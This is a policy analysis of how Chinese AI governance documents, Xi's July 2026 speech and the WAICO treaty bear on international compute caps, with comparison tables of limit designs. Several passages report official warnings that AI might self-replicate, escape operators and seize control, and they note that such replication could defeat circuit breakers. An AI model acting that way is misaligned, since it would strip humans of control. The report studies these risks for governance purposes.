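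In China's official guidance, then, denying a country chips is one of the dangers that AI governance should reduce. Suppose American negotiators proposed withholding advanced chips from any country that refused a cap on training runs, arguing that an uncontrolled system could harm everyone. Chinese negotiators could reply that withholding the chips would also create a safety risk. The Americans would then have to argue that the danger from an uncontrolled system was greater, rather than assume that restriction was the safe choice.

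Classifying a loss of imported parts as a "safety" risk sounds stranger in English than in Chinese, because 安全 means both safety and security. For a Chinese official, this is as natural as a European official listing gas supplies under energy security. TC260 itself uses both "safety risks" and "safety and security risks" in English. An American could fairly answer that a threat to China's chip supply concerns economic security and should not carry the same weight as a threat to human life.

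Still, the safety concern is real. TC260 asks operators to keep AI computing platforms running without interruption and to promptly repair flaws in their hardware and software. If a hospital relies on an AI system for diagnosis and a foreign supplier can no longer send updates or spare parts, its patients are less safe. This is a good reason not to cut off systems already in use, but a much weaker reason to sell 100,000 new chips to a laboratory that wants to train a larger model.

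This objection and the Initiative's mostly do not apply to a universal limit, and a cap on training runs would not interrupt anyone's supply of chips. Enforcement would cause trouble if the treaty's members punished a violator or an outsider by refusing to sell it chips. Even then, TC260 did not rank its 26 risks, and a government may accept more of one risk to reduce another.

Yang Miaoxin, Zhang Shenglan and Li Qing (2024) make a broader version of the complaint in *大国博弈背景下人工智能对全球产业链安全的影响与治理*, a Chinese study of AI and global industrial chains. They argue that great-power rivalry has produced a monopoly of computing power (算力垄断). They blame this monopoly, along with control of data and competition over algorithms, for technological dependence, closed markets and an unequal division of benefits. By this reasoning, a compute limit would have to address who owns computing power as well as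 how much of it a laboratory may use.

To reduce supply risk, TC260 mainly wants China to diversify its suppliers, release AI technologies under open-source terms, and develop chips, frameworks and software jointly with others. If those efforts succeed, China will depend less on foreign chips, and other countries will find it harder to enforce any limit by withholding them.

The committee does not object to export controls as such. It tells Chinese developers who provide models and algorithms abroad to comply with "export control requirements", so the same framework treats foreign restrictions as a risk and compliance with China's own as a safeguard. China has since gone further with new export controls on AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, covered them in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in October 2026, but did not expect them to end the open release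 of model weights. China would presumably call its controls necessary, as Washington does with its own.

### Compute as a criterion

In version 1.0, TC260 also came close to recommending a compute threshold. It proposed that China register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and systems used in particular industries. These systems would need safety protection throughout their life, from design and research to maintenance.

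TC260 gave no number for the threshold and left "computing capacity" vague. The term might mean the operations used to train a system, the hardware it runs on or the speed at which it works. It is also unclear whether a system must reach the threshold in both computing and reasoning. If so, a model that used enormous compute but reasoned badly would not need to be registered. Like the European and Californian thresholds, this one would impose duties, not a ban. The proposal is the best evidence in these documents that Chinese experts accept compute as a reason for closer regulation, at least by Chinese regulators.

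TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025, seven weeks after the Action Plan, and changed how it sorts risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. A system's level depends on where people use it, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Sheehan and Singer's (2025) Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, gives the same three factors. Compute is not one of them, though a regulator could use it as a rough guide to intelligence.

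These factors work better for finished products than for training runs. A chatbot for schools has a known setting and a countable number of users, but a general-purpose model halfway through training can be graded only on its level of intelligence, which is hard to predict. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks, according to Sheehan and Singer. SESEC says the standard covers the classification and grading of AI *applications*, which also suggests a focus on products.

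Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists "open-source and supply chain security" among the new version's governance measures, which indicates that TC260 still regards supply chains as part of AI safety. It is weaker evidence that the committee repeated its charge of malicious export restrictions, so the case that Chinese guidance treats chip denial as a safety risk depends mainly on version 1.0.

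Version 2.0 also treats too much computing as a possible problem. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports TC260's warning that the "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure" is using up electricity, land and water faster. The Action Plan had also aimed to "avoid redundant investment and resource waste". A government with these concerns is likely to want planning permission and better coordination between provinces, neither of which has much to do with the size of a single training run. But Chinese officials would not find it strange for the state to tell companies where, or whether, to build data centres.

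### Loss of control in version 2.0

TC260 had already warned in 2024 that AI might copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It listed this risk last, as an ethical one. The only technical measure it paired with it was emergency controls for AI in important sectors such as government and critical infrastructure, which would do little about a system in a private laboratory.

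In 2025, China's AI safety framework gave loss of control far more prominence. It added a governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It also added an appendix whose leading principle, Sheehan and Singer report, is that humans should keep the final say over AI systems at critical stages. For extreme situations, it proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control", reviving Zhang Jun's 2023 call at the Security Council for a stop button. Jiang writes that TC260 now thinks it "cannot be excluded" that AI will make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new approach a "major leap".

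A supporter of compute caps could use this to argue for limits on training. A circuit breaker works only if operators notice the danger in time and the system has not already copied itself to machines elsewhere. TC260 itself describes AI that improves suddenly and replicates, and either could make the circuit breaker fail. A limit on training would apply before such a system existed. TC260 did not draw that conclusion. Its measures assume that developers will build powerful systems and need reliable ways to stop them, as does most Western safety guidance.

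Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" more broadly than supporters of a compute cap might like. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists might learn from AI how to make them. This is misuse by people, and filtering training data, which TC260 lists among its remedies, may reduce it without any limit on compute. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a system ceasing to work as its rules or people's wishes require and people losing the ability to manage it. A treaty to prevent loss of control would have to specify which meaning it used, because an ordinary malfunction could count under the first.

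The framework is also more cautious about open source. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open model weights, including the risk that criminals will use them to train "malicious models". They are unsatisfied with its proposed remedy, which is to assess more closely the flaws that spread from one model to others. The framework's caution makes it seem more likely that the Action Plan's qualification about "non-sensitive" resources was deliberate. A year earlier, TC260 had recommended open source as protection against a loss of foreign supplies, and China still has that reason to favour it.

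None of this binds Chinese companies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists version 2.0 among voluntary guidance. But in China such guidance can quickly become rules. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a list of standards to implement it, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, oversaw version 2.0, and experts from Alibaba and Huawei contributed. TC260 has since moved on to version 3.0, which Concordia AI covered in September 2026.

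Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was written mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting at which China presented a different and vaguer AI initiative. The domestic audience makes the framework's warnings more credible evidence of what Chinese experts believe, since they were addressing their own regulators and companies, but less useful evidence of what China would negotiate. Sheehan and Singer do not see the framework as laying the groundwork for a particular international agreement.

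Chinese experts also disagree about how urgent the problem is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a major state-affiliated think tank's report, which acknowledges the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) but makes it a medium-to-low priority because the think tank thought it unlikely in the near term. Officials who share that view could support emergency switches and testing, which cost little, and still see no reason to give up large training runs.

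## July 2026: Xi's Shanghai speech and the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping raised the danger of losing control of AI at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, before an audience from more than 100 countries and international organisations. China's most detailed earlier warnings about this danger were in technical guidance for its own regulators and companies. In the same speech, Xi objected to governments that invoke national security too freely. On 16 July, 29 states had signed a treaty to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Unlike China's earlier multilateral texts on AI, the treaty can bind the states that ratify it.

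### Human control and national security in the same point

The second of the four points in Xi's speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), was about safety. He said countries should set up laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence, he asked them to jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others.

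China had made similar demands before, but separately. In the 2023 Initiative, the complaint about obstruction and the clause on human control belonged to different proposals, and the 2025 Action Plan softened both. Xi restored the word "always" to the demand for human control and combined that demand with the complaint. The Initiative had addressed its human control clause to research and development organisations, whereas Xi addressed countries and listed tools that fall mostly to governments. A monitoring system could easily include a duty to report large training runs, though Xi named no measure that specific.

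Xi named no country in his complaint, and he did not mention chips or computing power in the speech. Ng and Chan (2026) nevertheless reported his remark as a rebuke to Washington over its curbs on sharing technology, in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected the remark to compute in a Xinhua commentary. Immediately after quoting Xi's sentence on national security, they complained that many developing countries are short of computing power, data and talent. They argued that deliberate technology barriers (技术壁垒) would widen the gap and increase risk.

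Xi said AI should be 安全可控 ("secure and controllable" in the official English) and that governments should not stretch the concept of 国家安全 (national security). Both phrases use 安全, which means both safety and security. He was contrasting everyone's security with one country's, though an English speaker might expect a contrast between safety and security. Earlier in the speech, he had made "common security" a goal for all.

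A government that wants to restrict AI therefore needs a reason that other countries share. If it argues that nobody can yet control systems above a certain size, and accepts the restriction itself, Xi's first demand supports its argument and his second does not apply. The second does apply if the government argues that the Chinese army might use the chips, because the restriction then protects one country by keeping another weaker.

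Restrictions with mixed reasons are harder to classify. Washington might refuse to sell chips to Chinese laboratories on the ground that they could lose control of a model. Losing control would endanger everyone, but American laboratories could do so too, and the refusal would not restrain them. Beijing would almost certainly call this overstretching national security. The Chinese verb, 泛化, means to apply something too broadly, which implies that a narrower use of national security is legitimate. But every government thinks its own use is narrow, and Xi gave no test for deciding such cases.

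The sentence could also be awkward for China. A treaty that limited compute would need inspections. If Beijing turned inspectors away to protect its secrets, other countries could fairly accuse it of placing its own security above theirs, and they would quote Xi's sentence when they did.

### Loss of control

At the end of the speech, Xi returned to the danger and said, in the official English, that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese, but not the English, the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve these measures (越要及时完善) and the more precisely they must judge how strict to be. Supporters of a compute limit could cite the call for prompt improvement, since they think progress has outrun the available safeguards. Opponents could cite the call for precision, because compute is a rough measure of danger and a limit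 could stop harmless runs along with dangerous ones.

Xi did not define loss of control, and analysts disagree about how seriously to take the phrase. The Xinhua commentary suggests a mild reading. In it, Wei and colleagues mention AI slipping out of control and turning against human welfare, but the specific dangers they name are biased algorithms, echo chambers and misuse of data. They also write that making AI trustworthy does not mean putting shackles (枷锁) on its development. China could accept a reporting threshold without contradicting that statement, but a ban on the largest training runs would be harder to reconcile with it.

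### Two documents issued with the speech

Two of the documents that China published alongside Xi's speech deal with computing power and safety. The first is a summary of the conference's positions, published in English in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). A chair's statement is the host's account, so it does not prove that every delegation agreed with every line. The second is the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development, here called the cooperation plan to distinguish it from the 2025 Action Plan. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, drew up the cooperation plan with other departments, and Beijing News published the Chinese text.

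| Subject | Xi's speech | Chair's Statement | Cooperation plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI must "always" be under it | AI must "always" remain under it | Only "controllable" (可控), as an ethical principle |
| Loss of control | Measures must keep improving | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Overstretching national security | Opposed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Computing power | Not mentioned | Large clusters in regions rich in new energy | Services for developing countries |
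| Supply chains | Not mentioned | "Stability" | Not mentioned |
| Chips | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The complaint about national security appears only in the speech, just as such complaints appeared in speeches but not in documents in 2024 and 2025. Human control also appears in the Chair's Statement, but the ministries' cooperation plan assigns nobody a task related to it.

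In the Chair's Statement, China also called on the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence", give large language models guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. This partly revives a request that Zhang Jun made of companies at the Security Council in 2023 and that the Initiative then omitted. The new call is weaker because it lets companies proceed with care, whereas Zhang wanted them to avoid some technologies altogether. The concern behind it is also different. The call follows a warning about threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, so China was probably thinking more of cyberattacks than of AI that escapes its operators' control.

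In the statement, China also calls on governments to consider "international economic and trade rules for AI" and to keep AI supply chains stable. Depending on their content, such rules might protect the chip trade from export controls. If they did, a coalition that hoped to enforce a compute cap by withholding chips would need an exception.

*New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Yao, 2026) explained the Chair's Statement to Xinhua's readers. Yao, who runs an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, took the statement's call for "agile governance" to mean that governments cannot bind changing innovation with "fixed, unchanging rules". A permanent treaty ceiling of, say, 10^26 FLOP would be that kind of rule, but the objection would apply less to a ceiling that treaty members reviewed every year. Yao wanted governments always to hold "the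 line of security and control", and did not argue against limits in general.

### Computing power as a service

In the second of the cooperation plan's eight actions, China proposes to connect computing facilities, provide affordable computing services (普惠智算服务) to developing countries, and build green-powered infrastructure with them. In 2025 China had called on the world to build computing power faster, and it now offers to supply some. The plan gives no amounts, prices or dates, and the official English summary, Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026), says only that computing services should be "more inclusive".

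Unlike a chip seller, a data centre owner who rents out computing power keeps the hardware, can see roughly how much of it each customer uses, and can cut a customer off. This makes it convenient to apply a compute threshold through the owner, for instance by requiring customers to register any training run above a certain size. China attached no such condition, but it could if it became a major supplier. Countries that rented from it would then depend on its decisions much as Chinese companies now depend on American decisions.

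The American rule of November 2026 also addresses the market for rented compute. China can supply chips as well as rent out compute. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report for the Shanghai conference, describes Skyvast Cloud, a Malaysian company whose AI infrastructure runs on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open-source models. This example shows that the United States is not the only possible source of chips, though one company is little evidence of how many China can spare.

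Under the plan's seventh action, on safety, countries would share information about cyber threats, help one another in emergencies and prevent misuse. They would also study how to make AI more transparent and easier to interpret, and set up an open platform for best practices. Xinhua's first summary calls this cooperation on "AI security and governance", while Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) calls it "AI safety governance". The first translation fits better, since the most concrete tasks are about cybersecurity. The action includes no common tests or risk tiers that a compute threshold could trigger.

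The third action, on open source, might offer more support for a limit. It promotes sharing general-purpose large models but also proposes that countries jointly write compliance rules and safety guidelines (安全准则) for open-source AI. Governments that wanted to keep the weights of the most capable models private could propose that in the guidelines, although they would be arguing against the action's main purpose.

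### What WAICO can and cannot do

The cooperation plan does not name WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". Foreign minister Wang Yi signed WAICO's founding agreement for China on 16 July. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, whose purpose is to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. The first signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan.

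Five more countries, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 31 July in the presence of Chinese Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, and the South China Morning Post counted 38 by mid-August.

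Magliveras, a professor of international law, explains in an article-by-article analysis (2026) that the WAICO agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. It is unclear how soon the other signatories will ratify. Any member may later leave with a year's notice, so a government that wanted to train a model forbidden by a WAICO-based compute limit could give notice, wait out the year and then train it.

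According to Magliveras's summary of Article 2, the members want to make AI available to all, jointly establish an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing it, bridge the AI divide and address risks together. Non-discrimination, which China had already called for in declarations, is now in a treaty. Because it is stated as a purpose, it guides the organisation but doesn't oblige any member to sell or share anything. It would also count in favour of a universal limit and against one that singled out particular countries.

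Under Article 3, WAICO is to match members that need AI products or help with members that can supply them, build skills, support open source and cooperate with other organisations. It is also to "align and coordinate" its members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to promote convergence with the UN's work. None of these functions lets it cap or allocate compute, license training runs, inspect data centres or punish members. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency combines promotion with control, and its statute has provided for inspections from the start.

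WAICO is most likely to affect compute through standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's functions. A shared method for measuring the compute used in a training run would fit well within that function, and any threshold or cap would need one. But coordinating standards does not make them compulsory. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will have real influence or will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards.

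Magliveras suggests that WAICO might issue binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, but he does not identify an article that would oblige members to obey them. If WAICO could bind its members, its voting rules would matter. The Council, where members make decisions, first seeks consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, 20 would be enough to meet, and 14 of them could outvote the other six. (Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20.) China would have no veto under these rules, although in 2023 it had called for decisions by consensus.

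WAICO would still be a poor place to negotiate a limit on frontier training. Article 3 confines it to civilian AI, so a training run in a military laboratory would be outside its remit. SESEC's list does not include the United States, Japan, South Korea or any EU country. China is the only country on it whose laboratories train models near the frontier, so a cap agreed among the members would mostly bind China. The members also could not enforce a limit on outsiders by withholding chips, because the companies that design and make the best chips are based outside the member countries. WAICO may also accept money from companies if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes, which could create a conflict of interest if it regulated those companies.

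### The American response

Washington's best-known response to WAICO is a letter that the State Department had drafted but not sent by mid-August. It was written for the 35 countries that had signed an American-backed AI Opportunity Statement in June. In it, the department warns them against "duplicative initiatives" and tells them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to ChinaTechNews's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The draft is undated and mentions neither China nor WAICO, but its timing and contents leave little doubt that WAICO prompted it.

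The letter would protect Pax Silica, a group the United States founded in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel to cooperate on AI supply chains. By August its declaration had 25 signatories. Countries can currently belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO, but the State Department's draft would discourage this. If it succeeded, a universal compute limit would require agreement between two blocs, and governments that might have mediated would have had to choose a side.

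China can present the letter as proof of the "exclusive groups" it has opposed since 2023 and point out that WAICO is open to every state. It has a good case on formal grounds, but the Council must approve each application, and WAICO is not a neutral venue for American officials because China proposed it, hosts it and largely designed it.

American chip controls also apply to some of WAICO's members. The November rule added licence requirements for five countries, including three founding members, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil. Singapore, which helped to found Pax Silica, is also on the list, so the rule does not look like a punishment for joining WAICO.

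### The UN and the right to choose a path

China still calls the UN the main place to govern AI, even though it has founded its own organisation. In June 2026 it published a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that at the launch, Zhou Haibing of the planning commission described the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance and said China rejected "closed and exclusive development models" and technological monopolies. Zhou was repeating a complaint about monopoly that the 2025 Action Plan had left out.

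WAICO, however, operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). The UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July and discussed early findings from a new scientific panel. China supported both bodies in the Chair's Statement. Magliveras thinks neither can lead to binding regulation and notes that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. China's preferred forum therefore has no treaty that could include a compute limit, and WAICO, the treaty organisation China created, has no power over compute.

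On 23 July China released a position paper on cyber governance for another UN meeting, in New York, on the security of information and communications technologies. According to ChinaTechNews, China uses the paper to ask states to respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and to assert that all states have the right to "independently choose their paths" in developing digital and intelligent technology. A government could cite this, like the "independent development" language in the 2024 Shanghai Declaration, against a cap that others tried to impose on it, but hardly against a treaty it had chosen to join. The paper would be more of an obstacle to inspections, because a state that regards its data centres as sovereign territory will want to decide who enters them.

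### Red lines and easy subjects first

On 27 November, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a commentary that repeats both Xi's demand for human control and his complaint about national security. It goes further than Xi on two subjects. It calls for giving developing countries computing power (算力支持), along with training and lightweight applications. It also calls for governments to draw safety red lines that nobody may cross (不可逾越的安全红线), while leaving industry reasonable room to experiment.

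A red line forbids something, so it is much closer to a cap than a tier or an assessment is. In their July report, Yao's team at Fudan had also recommended drawing "clear red lines on security issues", while tolerating differences over development. Neither group said where the lines should be. They could be based on abilities, such as helping to make a weapon, on uses, or on an amount of compute.

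The *Qiushi* commentary also contains the most practical obstacle to a compute limit in any of the 2026 texts. It opposes pushing a single regulatory template on countries at different stages of development. It considers a full agreement between rival blocs unlikely soon, so it recommends building trust through small projects on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Xi had asked for a global framework "at an early date" (早日), but under *Qiushi*'s approach governments would take up a limit on the largest training runs only after years of work on less disputed subjects.

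## Which compute limits would fit the texts

None of China's multilateral texts mentions a limit on computing power, so none endorses or forbids one. But they contain many objections to particular ways of restricting AI, and these objections apply to some compute limits far more than to others.

Five questions help assess how well a compute limit fits China's texts: who sets it, whether it binds those who set it, what purpose they can show for it, how it affects countries that are behind, and who controls the hardware and the checks on it. The questions are this report's own, and China has never published such a list. They don't assess whether Beijing would sign a limit.

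### Five tests and the clauses behind them

Since 2021, China has asked for technology rules that states negotiate together. The Initiative calls for consensus, a larger voice for developing countries and UN talks on an institution to govern AI. The Action Plan, which UNCTAD reprints with the Initiative, calls the UN the "main channel". A limit that one country sets alone doesn't meet this demand for joint negotiation. It is less clear whether a limit negotiated by a smaller group would also fall short, since China founded WAICO outside the UN and can't easily insist that only the UN may write rules.

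The Initiative and the Shanghai Declaration both demand "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", so one test of a limit is whether it also binds the countries that set it. This test is the easiest to apply, because anyone can read a rule and see whom it covers. But a rule may cover both sides and still restrict one more than the other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants AI safety agreements that would place "some constraints" on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. A Chinese negotiator would ask why only the American constraints had to be modest.

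A rule's purpose is harder to observe. In the Chinese version of the Initiative, China objects to obstructing other countries "maliciously", and in July 2026 Xi objected to overstretching national security just after demanding that AI stay under human control. Both objections depend on motive, so the test uses conduct as evidence of it: whether those who wrote the rule have accepted a burden themselves, and whether the rule matches the danger they describe. What officials and their supporters say about the rule also counts.

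Two clauses support judging a compute limit by its effect on countries that are behind. The UN General Assembly emphasised in 2024 that member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in AI, and China's Shanghai Declaration of the same week called for "fair distribution of AI infrastructure". Whether a cap helps those countries depends on what it is compared with. A cap that stops everyone where they are today falls short of equality because it leaves the leader ahead, but it may still be better than a race in which the gap is growing. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put this year's planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion over three years.

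The test of who controls the hardware has the weakest support in the texts, because no clause mentions inspectors or encryption keys. The closest passages are the Initiative's objection to "technological monopolies" and the appeal to digital sovereignty in China's July 2026 position paper. China's treatment of Nvidia in 2025 is better evidence for this test than either passage.

China itself would fail some of these tests. It wrote its export licensing rules for gallium and germanium unilaterally, giving the countries that buy those metals no say.

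### Six designs

| Design | Who sets it | Does it bind its authors? | Purpose they can show | Effect on countries behind | Control of hardware and checks | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state's export ban | One government | No | Mostly keeping a lead | They lose the best chips | The exporter | Poor |
| Location checks built in by one country's suppliers | One government and its companies | Only if chips at home carry them too | Enforcing export rules, so far | More dependence | The suppliers' country | Poor |
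| Licensing club of allies | The members | Only if they license their own training | Credible if they limit themselves | Outsiders lose access | The members | Poor to fair |
| National thresholds with reporting | Each government | Yes | Finding models that need testing | Small | Each government | Good |
| Cap per training run agreed at the UN | The states that negotiate it | Yes | Preventing dangerous models | They can reach the cap, but not models already above it | Open to negotiation | Good, with a gap |
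| Cap on total chips with inspections | The treaty's members | Yes | Preventing dangerous models | A freeze holds them back; a common ceiling doesn't | Joint inspectors, if members agree | Depends on the allocation |

The ratings in the last column are judgements. A reader who gives more weight to who writes a limit than to its effects could reasonably rate the chip cap higher or the club lower.

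### Limits that one country writes

Even a well-meant export ban would fail most of the tests, because one government writes it and exempts itself. American supporters of the chip controls also tend to defend them in terms that fail the purpose test. David Feith of the Hudson Institute writes that the American advantage in AI will last only if policy preserves it, and that this "is what export controls are for." Anthropic, the American AI company, argued for tight controls in a May 2026 post on how "to ensure America stays ahead". Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, would relax the rule that keeps China's chips a generation behind, but the rule they propose instead would keep America's total compute ahead.

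Governments commonly want a lead, but a lead is about relative position, and a danger that comes from the size of a training run is the same in California as in Hangzhou. A defender could argue that a lead is a safety measure because a country far ahead has room to slow down, though this would be more persuasive if the leading country had promised to do so.

China reacted sharply to the idea of location checks, even though they look milder than a ban because the buyer still gets the chip. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower chip, to comply with the American controls. The US government stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor" security risks in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in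 exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or "kill switch".

The regulator gave no evidence that the H20 contained such a feature. It may have had another motive, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips and a security scare about the main foreign supplier encourages that. After President Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 that December, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases and exclude the chips from domestic subsidy programmes, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). So Beijing was discouraging American chips for reasons that had little to do with tracking.

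Even so, the questioning shows how China would object to a check if the keys were held by an American company, which must obey American law. A location check reveals where a chip is, but a chip that can do this could probably also be built to shut down remotely. A remote shutdown could stop a Chinese hospital's computers during an unrelated dispute.

Joint control would remove much of this objection, at least for the countries that share control. The blog essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains one such proposal, from the scenario *Plan A* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, for chips that either the United States or China could halt at any time. Neither power could then use the switch without risking that the other would do the same. Brazil would have no such deterrent, although either government could stop its data centres. An arrangement that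 satisfied China on this test could therefore leave most of the Global South, for which China claims to speak, in the same position as China in 2025.

### A licensing club

The Biden administration's worldwide licensing system of January 2025 was the nearest thing yet to a licensing club, though Washington alone wrote the rules. It put most countries in a middle group, called Tier 2, and capped the computing power they could import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) adds that the system required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States. The report concludes that the aim was to preserve American dominance in frontier training and to make other countries depend on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. The requirement to keep half the compute in the United States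 is hard to explain as a precaution against losing control of AI, because a system can escape its operators there too.

Later American plans kept some of this. A draft rule would have made even close allies invest in American data centres before they could buy large quantities of chips, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026 without giving a reason (Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026)). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, American licensing draws even small buyers into "a comprehensive U.S. regulatory network". Another Fudan analysis describes the MATCH Act, a US House bill that would align allied controls on chipmaking equipment and further restrict China's access. China's phrase "exclusive groups" fits such arrangements well.

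A club would fit the texts much better if its members capped their own laboratories' compute first and sold chips to any country that accepted the same cap and the same inspectors. It would still conflict with the texts on who writes the rules, because countries that joined late would be accepting rules that others had written.

Most serious treaty proposals include this sort of club, because a compute limit achieves little if countries that refuse it can still buy chips freely. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) proposes that the United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up an agency to oversee it. Members would restrict sales of high-end hardware to non-members and offer technical support to countries that joined. The important difference from the American system is that China would be a member from the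 beginning.

### Thresholds with reporting

National compute thresholds fit the texts best, including the Shanghai Declaration's preference for national testing systems, but they don't stop any training run. They don't take chips away from anyone, and a country where no company trains large models has nothing to report.

They also fit China's preference for gradual steps, because governments could add to them later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which outlines the institute's draft treaty, suggests that the United States and China first track AI hardware at home and share limited information, then notify each other before major training runs, and only afterwards negotiate limits they can verify. For the first two steps, they would need only a common way to count operations and a threshold, which could be Europe's 10^25 FLOP or California's 10^26.

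### Caps on each training run

A per-run compute cap agreed at the UN would almost by definition meet the tests of authorship and self-binding if states wrote it into a treaty. The General Assembly can't impose one. States aren't negotiating such a treaty, but private groups have drafted caps in some detail. *How to Catch a GPU* collects the figures from the four proposals that give any: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, whose lead author is Aaron Scher; a "pause button" proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and Aguirre's.

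| Lead author | Bans training runs above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Bans computing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No ban; monitors clusters of more than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The last two proposals differ in how fast they would let a laboratory compute. At Aguirre's top speed, roughly that of 100,000 H100s running at their rated maximum, a laboratory could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days, so the caps on speed and total compute would restrict training to about the same degree. At Miotti's top speed, the same run would take more than three years. Few companies would wait that long, so the speed cap would be the main constraint. In 90 days, a laboratory could perform at most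 about 8×10^25 FLOP.

The height of a compute cap determines whom it stops. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is above this year's largest training runs, which use about 3×10^26, but the leaders would reach it in about a year at their recent rate of growth. They would then have to wait while others caught up, which is as close to equal opportunity as a cap can come. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop the leaders at once, but they would keep models trained with 300 times as much compute as the cap would allow for any new model.

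MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the most complete of the four, and its low cap would help latecomers. A laboratory would need only about 320 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, if each chip did 4×10^14 useful operations per second. Universities in many countries could afford that. Owning a hundred thousand chips would no longer help a company train a better new model, though it would still let the company serve existing models to far more customers.

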